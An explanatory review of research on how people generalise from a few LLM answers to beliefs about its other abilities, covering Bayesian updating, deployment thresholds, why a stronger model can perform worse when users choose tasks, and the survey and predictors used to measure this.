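# How people generalise from an LLM's answers to its performance on other questions, and what this means for deployment

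## Why do people have to guess what an LLM can do?

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Developers train it on billions of documents to capture the statistical patterns of language. The resulting system will attempt almost any task a person can put into words, from explaining a tax rule to drafting a letter of complaint.

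Users often cannot tell beforehand whether an LLM will do a task well or only attempt it. So they try it on a few questions and use the answers to judge what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalisation function" for how people move from answers they have seen to beliefs about other questions. These beliefs matter because people act on them when deciding which jobs to give a model.

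### More jobs than tests

People had to guess less about what older AI systems could do. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) gives an example from policing. A face-matching system has one job, which is to decide whether two photographs show the same face. Its developers define a correct output in advance, collect labelled examples and count the errors, so a police force can look up the error rate for that job. The same LLM, however, can draft an email, summarise a witness statement or sort referrals about people at risk, and each new use requires only a new prompt. Nobody can test every use because nobody can list them all beforehand.

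Developers test their models, mostly on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with the outputs that count as correct, so anyone can run a model on it and report a score. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a well-known benchmark, has questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, literature, law and business. A harder version, MMLU-Pro, includes a question about the average cranial capacity of *Homo erectus*. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick asks what anyone is supposed to learn from a right answer to that question.

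Benchmarks cover the range of paid work thinly and unevenly. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) counts 923 occupations and 18,796 pairings of an occupation with a task in O\*NET, the United States government's database of occupations. O\*NET also sorts work into 41 broad activities. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to those activities and found none for 17 of them, the physical and managerial ones. Even where benchmarks were matched, they may not test the activity well. Nine of the 21 benchmarks under "Assisting and Caring for Others" are, judging by their names, versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that gives little evidence of how well a model would care for people.

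Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, describe a similar skew in benchmarks for agents, which are LLM systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. Legal work is about 70% digital but makes up 0.3% of the test examples they mapped. They attribute the skew to benchmark designers favouring convenient tasks, with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to check.

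Vafa and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants an LLM to reply to her clients' emails. There is no benchmark she can consult for this, and she would struggle to make one. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, argue that the same activity becomes a different job when the materials, the tools and the worker's role change. Replying to a law firm's clients draws on different files and habits than replying to a plumber's, so a test designed for one would not suit the other. Even within one firm, drafting a reply for the owner to check differs from sending it in her name.

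Somebody then has to mark the replies. A good email can be written in many ways, so an answer key won't work, and Relins and Birks point out that a text can mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true. This kind of marking is expensive. According to One Useful Thing, experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic professional projects. Each task was several hours' work for a human, and other experts needed more than an hour to grade each one. A small firm will not do this for its email, and if it did, it would have to repeat the work when the next model came out.

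More testing could close part of the gap. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give developers a rule for when to stop looking for kinds of failure that no tester has yet seen. The developer keeps testing until, at a chosen level of confidence, the chance that the next task brings a new kind of failure is below a chosen limit. This guarantee holds only if the test tasks resemble those in later use, or differ from them in a known way, and developers of general-purpose models have trouble knowing how the two compare. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international panel of experts, makes the same objection to benchmark testing in general: patterns of use are hard to predict, and test conditions always differ from real use to some degree.

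Benchmark scores still have some value. Taken together, they seem to track a common underlying ability, as One Useful Thing acknowledges, and a model that scores higher on most of them is probably better at most things. But the owner of the inbox wants to know about one task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the capabilities of current systems "jagged", meaning that they vary widely between tasks. When they vary that much, an average over many tasks is a poor guide to any single one.

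### Trying a few questions

People often infer what someone can do from what they have already seen that person do. An employer uses an applicant's exam result to infer how they will cope with work the exam didn't cover. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024) gives the example of a friend who is fussy about other people's grammar and is therefore assumed to write good sentences. People seem to generalise about LLMs in much the same way. Someone who sees a model answer college physics questions may well expect it to manage elementary mathematics, and conclude nothing either way about Japanese literature.

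People who use LLMs a lot call the practice "vibe-testing". *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines it as evaluation through direct interaction, in which the user chooses both what to ask and how to judge the reply. Users often test a model on their own work; for example, a programmer might paste in a bug from last week. Others try the same prompt on every new model. The programmer Simon Willison asks for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and Mollick asks for an otter on a plane. They use the picture only to infer how the model will handle other requests.

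Organisations with more at stake often don't use benchmarks either. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined agents already in use. In three-quarters of its case studies, the team had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, live comparisons between versions and monitoring.

The comparison with the employer is weak in one respect. An employer who trusts an exam result relies on long experience of people, who can usually do the easy things in a subject if they can do the hard ones. Examiners choose their questions with that in mind. An exam result cannot show whether the same pattern holds for an LLM. Mollick advises interviewing a model as one would a job applicant, using realistic samples of the work it will do, and remarks that nobody would appoint a vice-president on the basis of SAT (American college-entrance test) scores alone. An interview is a better sample than an exam,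 but the interviewer still has to infer how the model will perform on work the interview did not cover.

### How far one answer should move a belief

Two terms keep the inference in order. A person's *prior belief* is their estimate, before seeing the model answer some other question, that it will answer a given question correctly. Their *posterior belief* is the estimate for that same question afterwards. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how a perfectly consistent reasoner gets from one to the other. Each hypothesis about the model gains or loses credence according to how strongly it predicted what happened:

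credence after the answer = credence before × chance of that answer if the hypothesis is true ÷ overall chance of that answer

A user who wants help with tax questions thinks the model is equally likely to get 90% or 50% of them right, so she puts the chance of a right answer to any one question at 70%. She asks one, and the answer is right. A right answer had a 90% chance if the model's accuracy is 90%, and a 70% chance overall, so the probability she assigns to 90% accuracy rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 64%. Her estimate for the next question is then 0.64 × 90% + 0.36 × 50%, or about 76%. If the answer had been wrong, the probability she assigns to 90% accuracy would have fallen to 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or about 17%, and her estimate for the next question to about 57%.

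| | Credence that the model gets 90% right | Credence that it gets 50% right | Expected success on the next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| After one right answer | 64% | 36% | 76% |
| After one wrong answer | 17% | 83% | 57% |

The wrong answer lowers her estimate by 13 points, while the right answer raises it by only 6. She expected a right answer, so a wrong one gives her more information. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the two changes are equal, at 4 points each (0.7 × 5.7 and 0.3 × 13.3). A fair reasoner's changes must balance this way, because if she could foresee that her estimate would rise on average, she should have raised it already. A right answer therefore does not cancel a wrong one, and after one of each, in either order, her estimate is about 61%, down from 70%.

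With low expectations the asymmetry turns round. Someone who hesitates between 50% and 10% expects success 30% of the time; a right answer then lifts the estimate to about 43%, and a wrong one lowers it only to 24%. So when a person reacts more strongly to a model's errors than to its successes, that alone is no sign of bias. It depends on what they expected, and on how large the difference is. (How people in fact weigh the two is a matter for experiments.)

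A user can follow the rule and still be wrong about the model. Suppose the model gets 30% of tax questions right, but the user has allowed only for 90% and 50%. No number of wrong answers will take her expectation below 50%. She lacks *calibration*, which is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. When a well-calibrated user gives each of a set of questions a 70% chance of success, the model answers about 70% of them correctly. The term also applies to a model's confidence in its own answers.

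Calibration is also not enough for good decisions. If a model answers seven out of ten questions correctly and a user gives it a 70% chance of being right on each one, her estimates are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help her tell which three questions she should answer herself.

### Ability and difficulty

The tax example treats all tax questions as interchangeable. They aren't, of course; some are harder. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind tests such as the Graduate Record Examination, handles this with two numbers. Every respondent has an *ability*, and every question, or item, has a *difficulty* on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, only the gap between them counts. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies it to LLMs, in a form equivalent to:

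chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above, and falls to 12% when ability is two units below. The theory was developed for human examinees, but it applies directly to LLMs. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that the LLMs take the place of the examinees and the benchmark questions become the items.

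Combined with Bayes' rule, this explains much of how people naturally read a test result. Suppose a user thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability of 0 or 2. If it answers a hard question (difficulty 2) correctly, the probability of the higher ability rises from 50% to 81%. A correct answer to an easy question (difficulty −2) raises it only to 53%, since a model of either ability would probably get it right. A wrong answer to the hard question lowers the probability to 36%, because even the more able model would often fail it. A wrong answer to the easy question lowers it to 13%, so on these assumptions a single silly mistake is strong evidence of lower ability.

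But the assumptions are strong. A single number has to summarise each respondent, and the same ordering of questions from easy to hard has to hold for every respondent. A question's difficulty also can't be determined from the question alone. Statisticians estimate it from the answers of a particular group, and a question that is hard for most people may not be hard for most LLMs, or the reverse. A user who calls a mistake "silly" is nearly always using the human ordering, because it is the only one she knows.

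The arithmetic is easy, but the owner of the inbox must first judge for herself which questions resemble one another and which are hard for an LLM. Until she does, she can't use a right answer about tax to predict how the model will handle her clients' emails. What do people infer when they see a model get something right or wrong? Are those inferences true of LLMs, or only of people, on whom everyone has practised making them? Where the inferences are false, which jobs do people give to a model that can't do them, and which do they withhold from one that can?

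## What is the human generalisation function?

The owner of the inbox has seen a model answer a tax question and must decide whether to let it answer her clients. Vafa and colleagues describe decisions like hers with several functions. The human generalisation function takes an answer she has seen and returns her belief that the model will answer another question correctly. The other functions connect that belief to the questions she then gives the model and how well it answers them.

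### When people choose the questions

If x is a question and f is a model, then f(x) is the model's answer. The correctness function t(x, f(x)) equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An email is harder to classify as right or wrong, and t could instead be a grade on a scale, but Vafa and colleagues use 1 and 0 for simplicity.

The usual way to evaluate a model is to fix in advance how often each question will come up. Call that share p(x). This suits a system with a single job, such as matching faces. The model's performance is then

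performance under p = Σ p(x) × t(x, f(x))

where Σ means adding up over all questions. The result is the share of right answers, with common questions counting for more. If 80% of the owner's emails ask for an appointment and 20% dispute a bill, and a model can handle only the appointments, it scores 80%.

With an LLM, somebody decides which emails it gets. Vafa and colleagues write h(x|f) for the *human deployment distribution*, which is how often each question goes to model f when people do the choosing. *Human-deployed performance* is the same sum with h in place of p:

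human-deployed performance = Σ h(x|f) × t(x, f(x))

An owner who knows that the model fails at disputes sends it only the appointments and gets 100%. An owner who believes the reverse sends it only the disputes and gets 0%, even though the model would answer any given question the same way for both owners.

Because h(x|f) depends on f, a change of model can alter the sum in two ways, by changing which answers are right and by changing which questions people ask. Machine-learning theory calls the more general version of this idea performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that a model may change the data it is applied to, and that a "distribution map" records which data go with which model. Vafa and colleagues study one cause of such a change, people's beliefs about what the model can do.

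People give different work to different models. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) examines how people use Claude, the company's family of LLMs, of which Opus is the most capable class. Among paying users of the chat site, Opus's share of coding tasks was 4 percentage points above average, and its share of tutoring tasks was 7 points below.

Users' choice of tasks also affects how good a model looks. METR, a research organisation, gives AI systems a fixed set of tasks and estimates the task length at which they succeed half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 2 hours. When Anthropic made a similar estimate from real use, it got about 3.5 hours for requests sent through its programming interface and about 19 hours on the chat site. Part of the gap arises because users can break a long job into steps and correct the model as they go, but Anthropic also points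 out that users bring tasks they are more confident will work. METR's estimate is a result under something like p, whereas the 19-hour estimate is a result under h and so partly reflects what users do.

### From an answer to a belief

So far h could be anything. Vafa and colleagues propose that it comes from a person's beliefs about the model. They write b(x|f) for the person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model f will answer question x correctly. In the simplest version, the person gives the model every question for which b(x|f) is above a threshold and keeps the rest.

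She bases these beliefs on the few questions she has tried. The human generalisation function, b(x|x′, f), is a person's belief about question x after she has seen the model's answer to a different question, x′. In the terms of the tax example, b(x|f) is her prior belief and b(x|x′, f) her posterior belief. The *belief change* is the difference:

belief change = b(x|x′, f) − b(x|f)

MIT gives the example of someone who sees an LLM answer questions about matrix inversion correctly and assumes it will do well at simple arithmetic. If she thought it was 80% likely to get the arithmetic right before seeing those answers and 95% likely after, the belief change is 15 percentage points. Her belief change about whether the model can recommend a good film may be zero.

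The definition doesn't require a person to reason well. It covers someone who thinks that LLMs do worse on Mondays as well as someone who applies Bayes' rule. The function can also be asymmetric. Seeing a model invert a matrix may persuade a person that it can add, but seeing it add would tell her very little about whether it can invert a matrix.

The human generalisation function is a property of the person. Suppose two models give the same answer to x′, word for word, and she knows nothing else about either. She must then hold the same belief about how each will do on x, although one may get x right and the other wrong. She can therefore have a false belief about one of the models even if both answers to x′ are correct.

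Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is simplified. It deals with one observed answer at a time, whereas a regular user has seen hundreds. Under certain assumptions, Bayes' rule could combine the changes from several single answers, but whether people combine them that way needs testing. Vafa and colleagues also estimate one function for everybody, from a survey of nearly 19,000 generalisations, though people presumably differ. The function may also shift as people get used to LLMs.

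### How sure is sure enough?

A belief of 80% doesn't settle whether to use the model. That depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that a right answer gains the user 1, that a wrong answer costs her α, and that not using the model gains and costs nothing. If her belief is b, using the model brings her on average

b × 1 − (1 − b) × α

She breaks even when b equals α × (1 − b), which rearranges to b × (1 + α) = α. So she should use the model when

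b ≥ α ÷ (1 + α)

The right-hand side is her *deployment threshold*.

| Cost of a wrong answer (α) | Deployment threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

If a wrong answer does 9 times as much harm as a right answer does good, she needs the model to be right at least nine times in ten. A clumsy reminder about a meeting may belong in the top row, but a wrong figure in a letter about a client's tax belongs much further down.

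*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to mark LLMs in tests. It proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, then giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus 9 for a mistake. Under this scheme, the model decides whether to answer, whereas in Vafa and colleagues' framework a person decides whether to ask.

The rule assumes that the alternative to using the model is worth nothing. That fits an email which would otherwise go unanswered. More often the owner would write it herself, and then she should compare the model with her own work. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derived the threshold for a person who either accepts an AI's recommendation or does the task on her own. If she gets a share a of such tasks right and the effort costs her λ, she should accept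 when

b ≥ a − λ ÷ (1 + α)

Say she gets 95% of her replies right, and the effort of writing one offsets half of what a right reply gains. If an error loses as much as a right reply gains, her threshold is now 70% rather than 50%, because she has a decent alternative. If an error loses 9 times as much, both rules give 90%. At 99 times as much, her threshold is 94.5%, below the 99% in the table, because she makes such errors too. (With that much to lose, she would do better not to reply at all, if she has the choice.) So high stakes alone don't always justify a 99% threshold, because when somebody has to do the job, the threshold can't be much higher than that person's own accuracy.

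### Why a better model can do worse

One model *dominates* another if it correctly answers every question that the other does. Under a fixed distribution, the dominant model can't score lower, because its t is at least as high on every question and both models' scores are sums of t weighted by the same p(x).

Vafa and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails once people choose the questions. Take a stronger model that dominates a weaker one. The stronger one is not perfect, so there is some question z that it gets wrong. The weaker one is not hopeless, so there is some question z′ that it gets right. These must be two different questions, because the stronger model, being dominant, gets z′ right as well. Now suppose that people ask the stronger model only z and the weaker model only z′:

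- h(z | stronger) = 1, so its human-deployed performance is 0%.
- h(z′ | weaker) = 1, so its human-deployed performance is 100%.

This proof shows that a reversal is possible, and it works because h can be anything. Vafa and colleagues say that they construct h adversarially, with the worst possible question for one model and a safe one for the other. The construction doesn't involve beliefs or the human generalisation function. The result holds even for two models that differ on only one question in a million. Swapping the questions, so that the stronger model gets z′ and the weaker one gets z, gives 100% for the stronger and 0% for the weaker. How often people's choices actually reverse the order is an empirical question, which is why Vafa and colleagues went on to compare eight LLMs.

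Theory can still narrow the possibilities by replacing the free h with a rule of behaviour. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker who sets up a project, lets an AI attempt it, and decides how long to spend checking and repairing the result. Checking less makes each project more likely to fail but lets her complete more of them. Qi and Wang prove that if she judges the AI's capability correctly, a more capable AI never reduces the number of projects that succeed. If she overestimates it by enough, a more capable AI can reduce that number, even below what she would have achieved alone.

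To illustrate the sizes their formulas imply, suppose the worker has 100 hours and each project takes an hour to set up.

| | Work or checking per project | Projects | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.15 hours | 47 | 32 |
| AI gets 25% right alone, and she knows it | 0.71 hours | 59 | 37 |
| AI gets 25% right alone, and she believes 50% | none | 100 | 25 |

In the last row, she skips the checks and starts more projects, which would be her best plan if the AI really did get half the projects right. Underestimating the AI does less harm in this model. She checks too much and gains less than she could, but a better AI still never makes her worse off. This is a mathematical model of an imagined worker whose projects are all alike, so she can be wrong about only one number. But it adds to the dominance proof by showing a case where the reversal needs a specific mistake of a specific size.

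Bansal and colleagues looked for a related effect in real classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. They trained some for accuracy and others for the expected payoff of the person and the AI together. The second kind of training did not reliably raise the actual payoff. On artificial data built to illustrate the idea, it raised the average payoff from 0.593 to 0.654 while cutting a simple classifier's accuracy from 86% to 69%. But on hospital records, where the task was to predict deaths, the payoff fell from 0.80 to 0.765.

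### Arithmetic and calculus

Vafa and colleagues give an example closer to what a sensible user might do. Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly, and Model 1 can do nothing else. Model 2 dominates Model 1 because it can also do multivariable calculus, though it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first.

A user tries both models and correctly concludes that Model 1 is good only for arithmetic. But she also concludes that Model 2 can do all mathematics, which is wrong. Her mistake is understandable, because a person who could do calculus in several variables could certainly do it in one.

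The original example has no numbers, so suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. "Net gain" is the number of right answers minus α times the number of wrong ones.

| | Right answers | Human-deployed performance | Net gain, α = 1 | Net gain, α = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, used for arithmetic | 100 of 100 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Model 2, used for all mathematics | 200 of 300 | 67% | 100 | −700 |
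| Model 2, used only for what it can do | 200 of 200 | 100% | 200 | 200 |

The user's human-deployed performance was higher with Model 1, but Model 2 gave her twice as many right answers. Human-deployed performance is the share of right answers among the questions a model receives, so it leaves out the 200 calculus questions that she never gave Model 1 and had to deal with in some other way.

Which model was better for her depends on how much harm an error does. Model 2's net score is 200 − 100α and Model 1's is 100. The two are equal when α is 1, and Model 2 is worse only when α is higher, meaning that an error does more harm than a right answer does good. Model 2 is better even when used this carelessly for someone brainstorming shop names, because a bad suggestion takes only a second to read, but it could be disastrous for someone checking the load on a bridge.

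The user in this example is overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated user can lose in the same way. Suppose she knows that Model 2 gets two-thirds of mathematics questions right but not which third it fails, so she gives it a 67% chance on every question. If each error loses her 1.5, her threshold is 60%, so she uses Model 2 for everything and nets 50, half of what Model 1 would have netted her. If each error loses her 9, her threshold is 90%, so she doesn't use Model 2 at all and nets nothing, while Model 1 would still have netted her 100. The weaker model is more useful to her because she can tell which questions to use it for.

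*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives an economic theory of a user who knows a model's general quality but not its reliability on the task in front of her. Gans calls this user "blind". He compares the model to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, with the long ones dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the way on long spans, so the average span length she experiences is 6.8 metres. If she won't tolerate an average above 6, she stays off the bridge and loses the safe spans along with the dangerous ones. Someone who could see the supports would cross the short spans and avoid the long ones. Gans shows that a user who can see where a model is reliable can gain from using it even when a blind user is right to refuse it.

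The blind user may also decide to use a better model. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and lowers the average she experiences to 3.4 metres, so she now crosses. She still spends 80% of the crossing on the longer spans and can't see which they are.

### In what sense is this alignment?

Vafa and colleagues describe the mismatch between what a model can do and what people infer it can do as an alignment problem. A model is aligned with the human generalisation function if a person can tell, after a few exchanges, which questions it can answer. In their example, Model 1 is aligned in this sense and Model 2 is not.

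In most writing on AI, alignment means getting a model to act in line with human values, such as ethical principles and social norms. Vafa and colleagues describe a different kind, alignment with people's generalisations, and a model can have either kind without the other. A medical assistant might be honest and careful in everything it writes, yet do so well on diagnoses that doctors also trust it on doses, where it is weak. That model would satisfy most people's values but fail where its users expect it to succeed. A model that writes working malware for anyone who asks is badly aligned with human values, but it is well aligned with its users' generalisations if it succeeds exactly where they expect it to.

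A model also doesn't have to resemble a person to be aligned in this sense, although resemblance would help because people have so much practice judging one another. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, give the example of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of language but still behaves just as people expect. They also distinguish alignment with a user's prior expectations from clarity, which is how certain she is about what the tool can do. A user can reach clarity about a tool that doesn't behave as she expected if she has enough experience with it or if its failures are easy to notice, but she needs fewer observations when the tool fits her expectations.

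This alignment depends on both the model and its users, so changing either can improve it. Ashesh Rambachan, one of the three authors, told MIT that developers should account for the human generalisation function when they train models or update them with human feedback. Better explanations of where a model fails would instead change what users expect of it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) cites a synthesis of more than 400 papers that treats alignment in general as a process in which AI and people adapt to each other. On that view, the fit between a model and its users is never permanent, because users revise their expectations and developers release new systems.

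Vafa and colleagues go further and propose that the best LLM is the one that lets people infer most reliably where it will succeed. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a model that got everything wrong would soon be entirely predictable but useless. The arithmetic example also counts against the proposal. The user judges Model 1 perfectly but wrongly trusts Model 2 with a whole subject that it can't do. Yet if she gains one point for each right answer and loses half a point for each error, she nets 150 points with Model 2 and only 100 with Model 1.

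## How has the function been measured?

Vafa and colleagues measured the human generalisation function with a survey. Respondents estimated how likely a large language model was to answer a question correctly (their prior belief). They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate (their posterior belief). Each pair of questions therefore yields one belief change.

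### The survey

Vafa and colleagues took the survey questions from benchmarks because each question needed a single right answer that a program could check. They used all 57 subjects in MMLU and 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection meant to be difficult for LLMs. They excluded six other tasks that they thought people would struggle to understand, and every question longer than 750 characters. This left 16,347 questions in 79 tasks.

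The respondents were English speakers on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each had to pass two comprehension checks, then judged 15 pairs of questions for $2.50. The median respondent took 12 minutes, or 48 seconds per pair, which isn't long to read two exam questions and make two estimates. The survey didn't name the LLM, so respondents had to rely on their existing impressions of LLMs.

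These are three of the pairs. In each case, respondents who saw the model get the first question right became more confident that it would get the second one right.

| Question the model answered correctly | Question on which respondents' confidence rose |
|---|---|
| How does a household divide extra income between spending and saving? | What is ((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))? |
| Three people in a football match swap positions several times. Where does Claire end up? | The same puzzle with different starting positions |
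| What did the philosopher David Hume think morality is based on? | Which is clearly wrong, stabbing a man in the heart or taking away a son's games because he skipped school? |

Some versions of the survey also included a question about respondents' reasons. One respondent wrote, "This question is just math, it should know", which sounds like an opinion about the question itself, regardless of how the model answered the other one. Researchers can subtract such opinions by measuring beliefs both before and after respondents see the model's other answer.

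Vafa and colleagues report 18,972 examples. They used 18,480 single responses to train models that predict belief changes. They kept the other 492 examples, which are pairs, for testing, and at least eight people judged each pair.

### Most pairs change nothing

Vafa and colleagues first ran a pilot survey using randomly drawn pairs. For most pairs, people gave the same estimate before and after. The first full stage, with 8,805 responses, showed the same pattern. They call the function *sparse*, meaning that most of its belief changes are zero.

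Part of the reason is that the pairs were drawn at random. If the 79 tasks were equally large, only about one pair in 79 would come from a single task. The rest would combine different tasks, such as astronomy and business law, and few people would expect an answer about one to reveal much about the other. A user trying out a model chooses questions related to what she wants it to do. The owner of the inbox, for example, would test it on an email. So the finding shows that people don't generalise between all questions, but it doesn't show that they rarely generalise in practice.

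People may also leave an estimate unchanged when their belief has shifted slightly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju studied this problem in data from a later experiment, described in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). The 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each of 30 trials, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future, on a scale from 0 to 100. This feedback was direct evidence about the task they were doing, yet *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports that 67.3% of the changes in their estimates were exactly zero and 76.4% were smaller than five points.

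Some of those people may not have changed their minds, but others may have rounded. Suppose someone thinks an AI is 80% reliable and holds that view as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers. One more right answer should then move her to (10 × 0.8 + 1) ÷ 11, or about 82%. If she thinks in steps of five or ten, she will still report 80%. She may also repeat her earlier answer because she is tired or doesn't think two points are worth reporting. Biswas and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from an unchanged report whether the person's belief changed.

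The same doubt applies to the question pairs. A zero could mean that the respondent saw no connection between the two questions, or that she saw a faint one but did not change her number. Many random pairs surely have no connection, but the survey probably overstates how many have no effect on beliefs.

### Finding the pairs that do

Sparsity made the survey expensive, because most of the money was spent on pairs of questions where seeing the answer to one did not change people's beliefs about the other. Covering every pair was also impractical, since 16,347 questions give about 267 million ways to choose one to show and another to ask about. Vafa and colleagues therefore needed a way to find the informative pairs.

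They used a *bandit* procedure to choose pairs of questions. It favours the pairs that have changed people's beliefs most often so far, but also tries others in case they do so more often. The name comes from the one-armed bandits in casinos, because a gambler choosing among slot machines faces the same problem.

The survey ran in seven stages. After each one, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, to predict from the text which pairs would change beliefs. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top 10% of BERT's ranking and the rest from lower down, in case BERT had wrongly ranked some kinds of pair low. The ranking improved over the stages, and more of the pairs near the top did change beliefs.

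Because the procedure deliberately collects pairs that change beliefs, belief changes are more common in the full dataset than they would be among random pairs. Estimating how often an answer changes a belief therefore requires the early part of the data, where the pairs were random.

### Predicting a change of belief

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether a computer could predict people's generalisations. A model receives the two questions and whether the LLM got the first one right, and estimates the probability that a person's belief about the LLM's performance on the second will change at all. The size and direction of the change don't matter, so a rise of one point counts the same as a fall of fifty.

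They scored the predictions against the majority response for each of the 492 test pairs. By that count, 43% of the pairs changed beliefs. Their main measure was AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that changed beliefs than to a randomly chosen pair that didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

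| Predictor | How it learned the task | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the first answer was right | Fitted to 18,480 responses | 0.60 |
| The same, plus whether both questions come from one task | Fitted to 18,480 responses | 0.69 |
| Numerical summaries of the two texts, fed to a standard classifier | Fitted to 18,480 responses | 0.68 |
| BERT | Fine-tuned on 18,480 responses | 0.81 |
| Llama-2 7B | Fine-tuned on 18,480 responses | 0.76 |
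| Llama-2 13B | Fine-tuned on 18,480 responses | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | Ten examples in the prompt | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | Ten examples in the prompt | 0.64 |

The simplest predictor does better than chance because people change their beliefs more often after a wrong answer. Adding whether the two questions belong to the same task raises the score to 0.69, still without using the text of either question. BERT, which uses both texts, reaches 0.81. So people's generalisations have a pattern beyond the assumption that an LLM is equally able across a subject, and some of that pattern can be recovered from the wording of the questions.

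It is harder to say how much of people's generalisation can be predicted, because of how Vafa and colleagues chose the test pairs. They wanted about half of the pairs to change beliefs, so they drew two-thirds from the top 1% of the bandit's ranking and one-third from the bottom 1%. This left out the middle 98%, where changes are hardest to predict. The balance between changes and non-changes is not itself a problem, because AUC always compares one of each.

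If none of the pairs from the bottom 1% changed beliefs, about 65% of the pairs in the top group must have done so. A program that used only a pair's group to predict changes would then score 0.79. If one in ten of the bottom pairs did change beliefs, it would score 0.72. BERT's 0.81 is therefore not far above what it could get by separating obviously related questions from obviously unrelated ones. Its score on random pairs could well be lower.

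AUC also depends only on the order of the probabilities, not on how accurate they are. To measure accuracy, Vafa and colleagues report the negative log-likelihood, an error measure that penalises confident mistakes and is better when lower. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.69. BERT scores 0.59, a modest improvement, while GPT-4 scores 0.79 and GPT-3.5 scores 0.91, both worse than always answering "50%". BERT's score matters because Vafa and colleagues later use BERT in place of human respondents when they score LLMs.

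BERT's performance also varied by subject. It ordered the test pairs perfectly when the second question came from high-school psychology, but its AUC for questions about sports was 0.20, so it mostly got the order backwards. Some subjects have as few as five pairs, so the extreme results may be due to chance.

### Do larger models know less about people?

BERT has about 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, while Llama-2 13B has 13 billion. Vafa and colleagues infer from BERT's stronger performance that some of the information needed to predict human generalisations "appears to be lost" as LLMs grow. They add that better prompts might have helped the newer models.

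The comparison with GPT-4 can't support that inference. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, continuing its training on 18,480 human responses and adjusting its parameters to fit them. GPT-4 saw ten responses in its prompt, and its parameters stayed the same. BERT may have done better because it had far more examples to learn from.

GPT-4 had other handicaps. OpenAI's interface didn't provide the model's probabilities, so Vafa and colleagues sampled five yes-or-no answers and took the average. That allows only six scores, from zero to five yeses, so many test pairs must have tied. The prompt also included a warning that many questions would be unrelated, although people's beliefs did change for 43% of the test pairs.

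Vafa and colleagues modelled their GPT prompts on the Llama-2 prompt, and they print a sample of the latter in their appendix. The sample describes the first answer as correct, then asks what a person should conclude from its being incorrect. This may be an error only in the appendix. If the real prompts had the same fault, it would have worsened the GPT models' results most, because Llama-2 had thousands of examples from which to learn which line to ignore.

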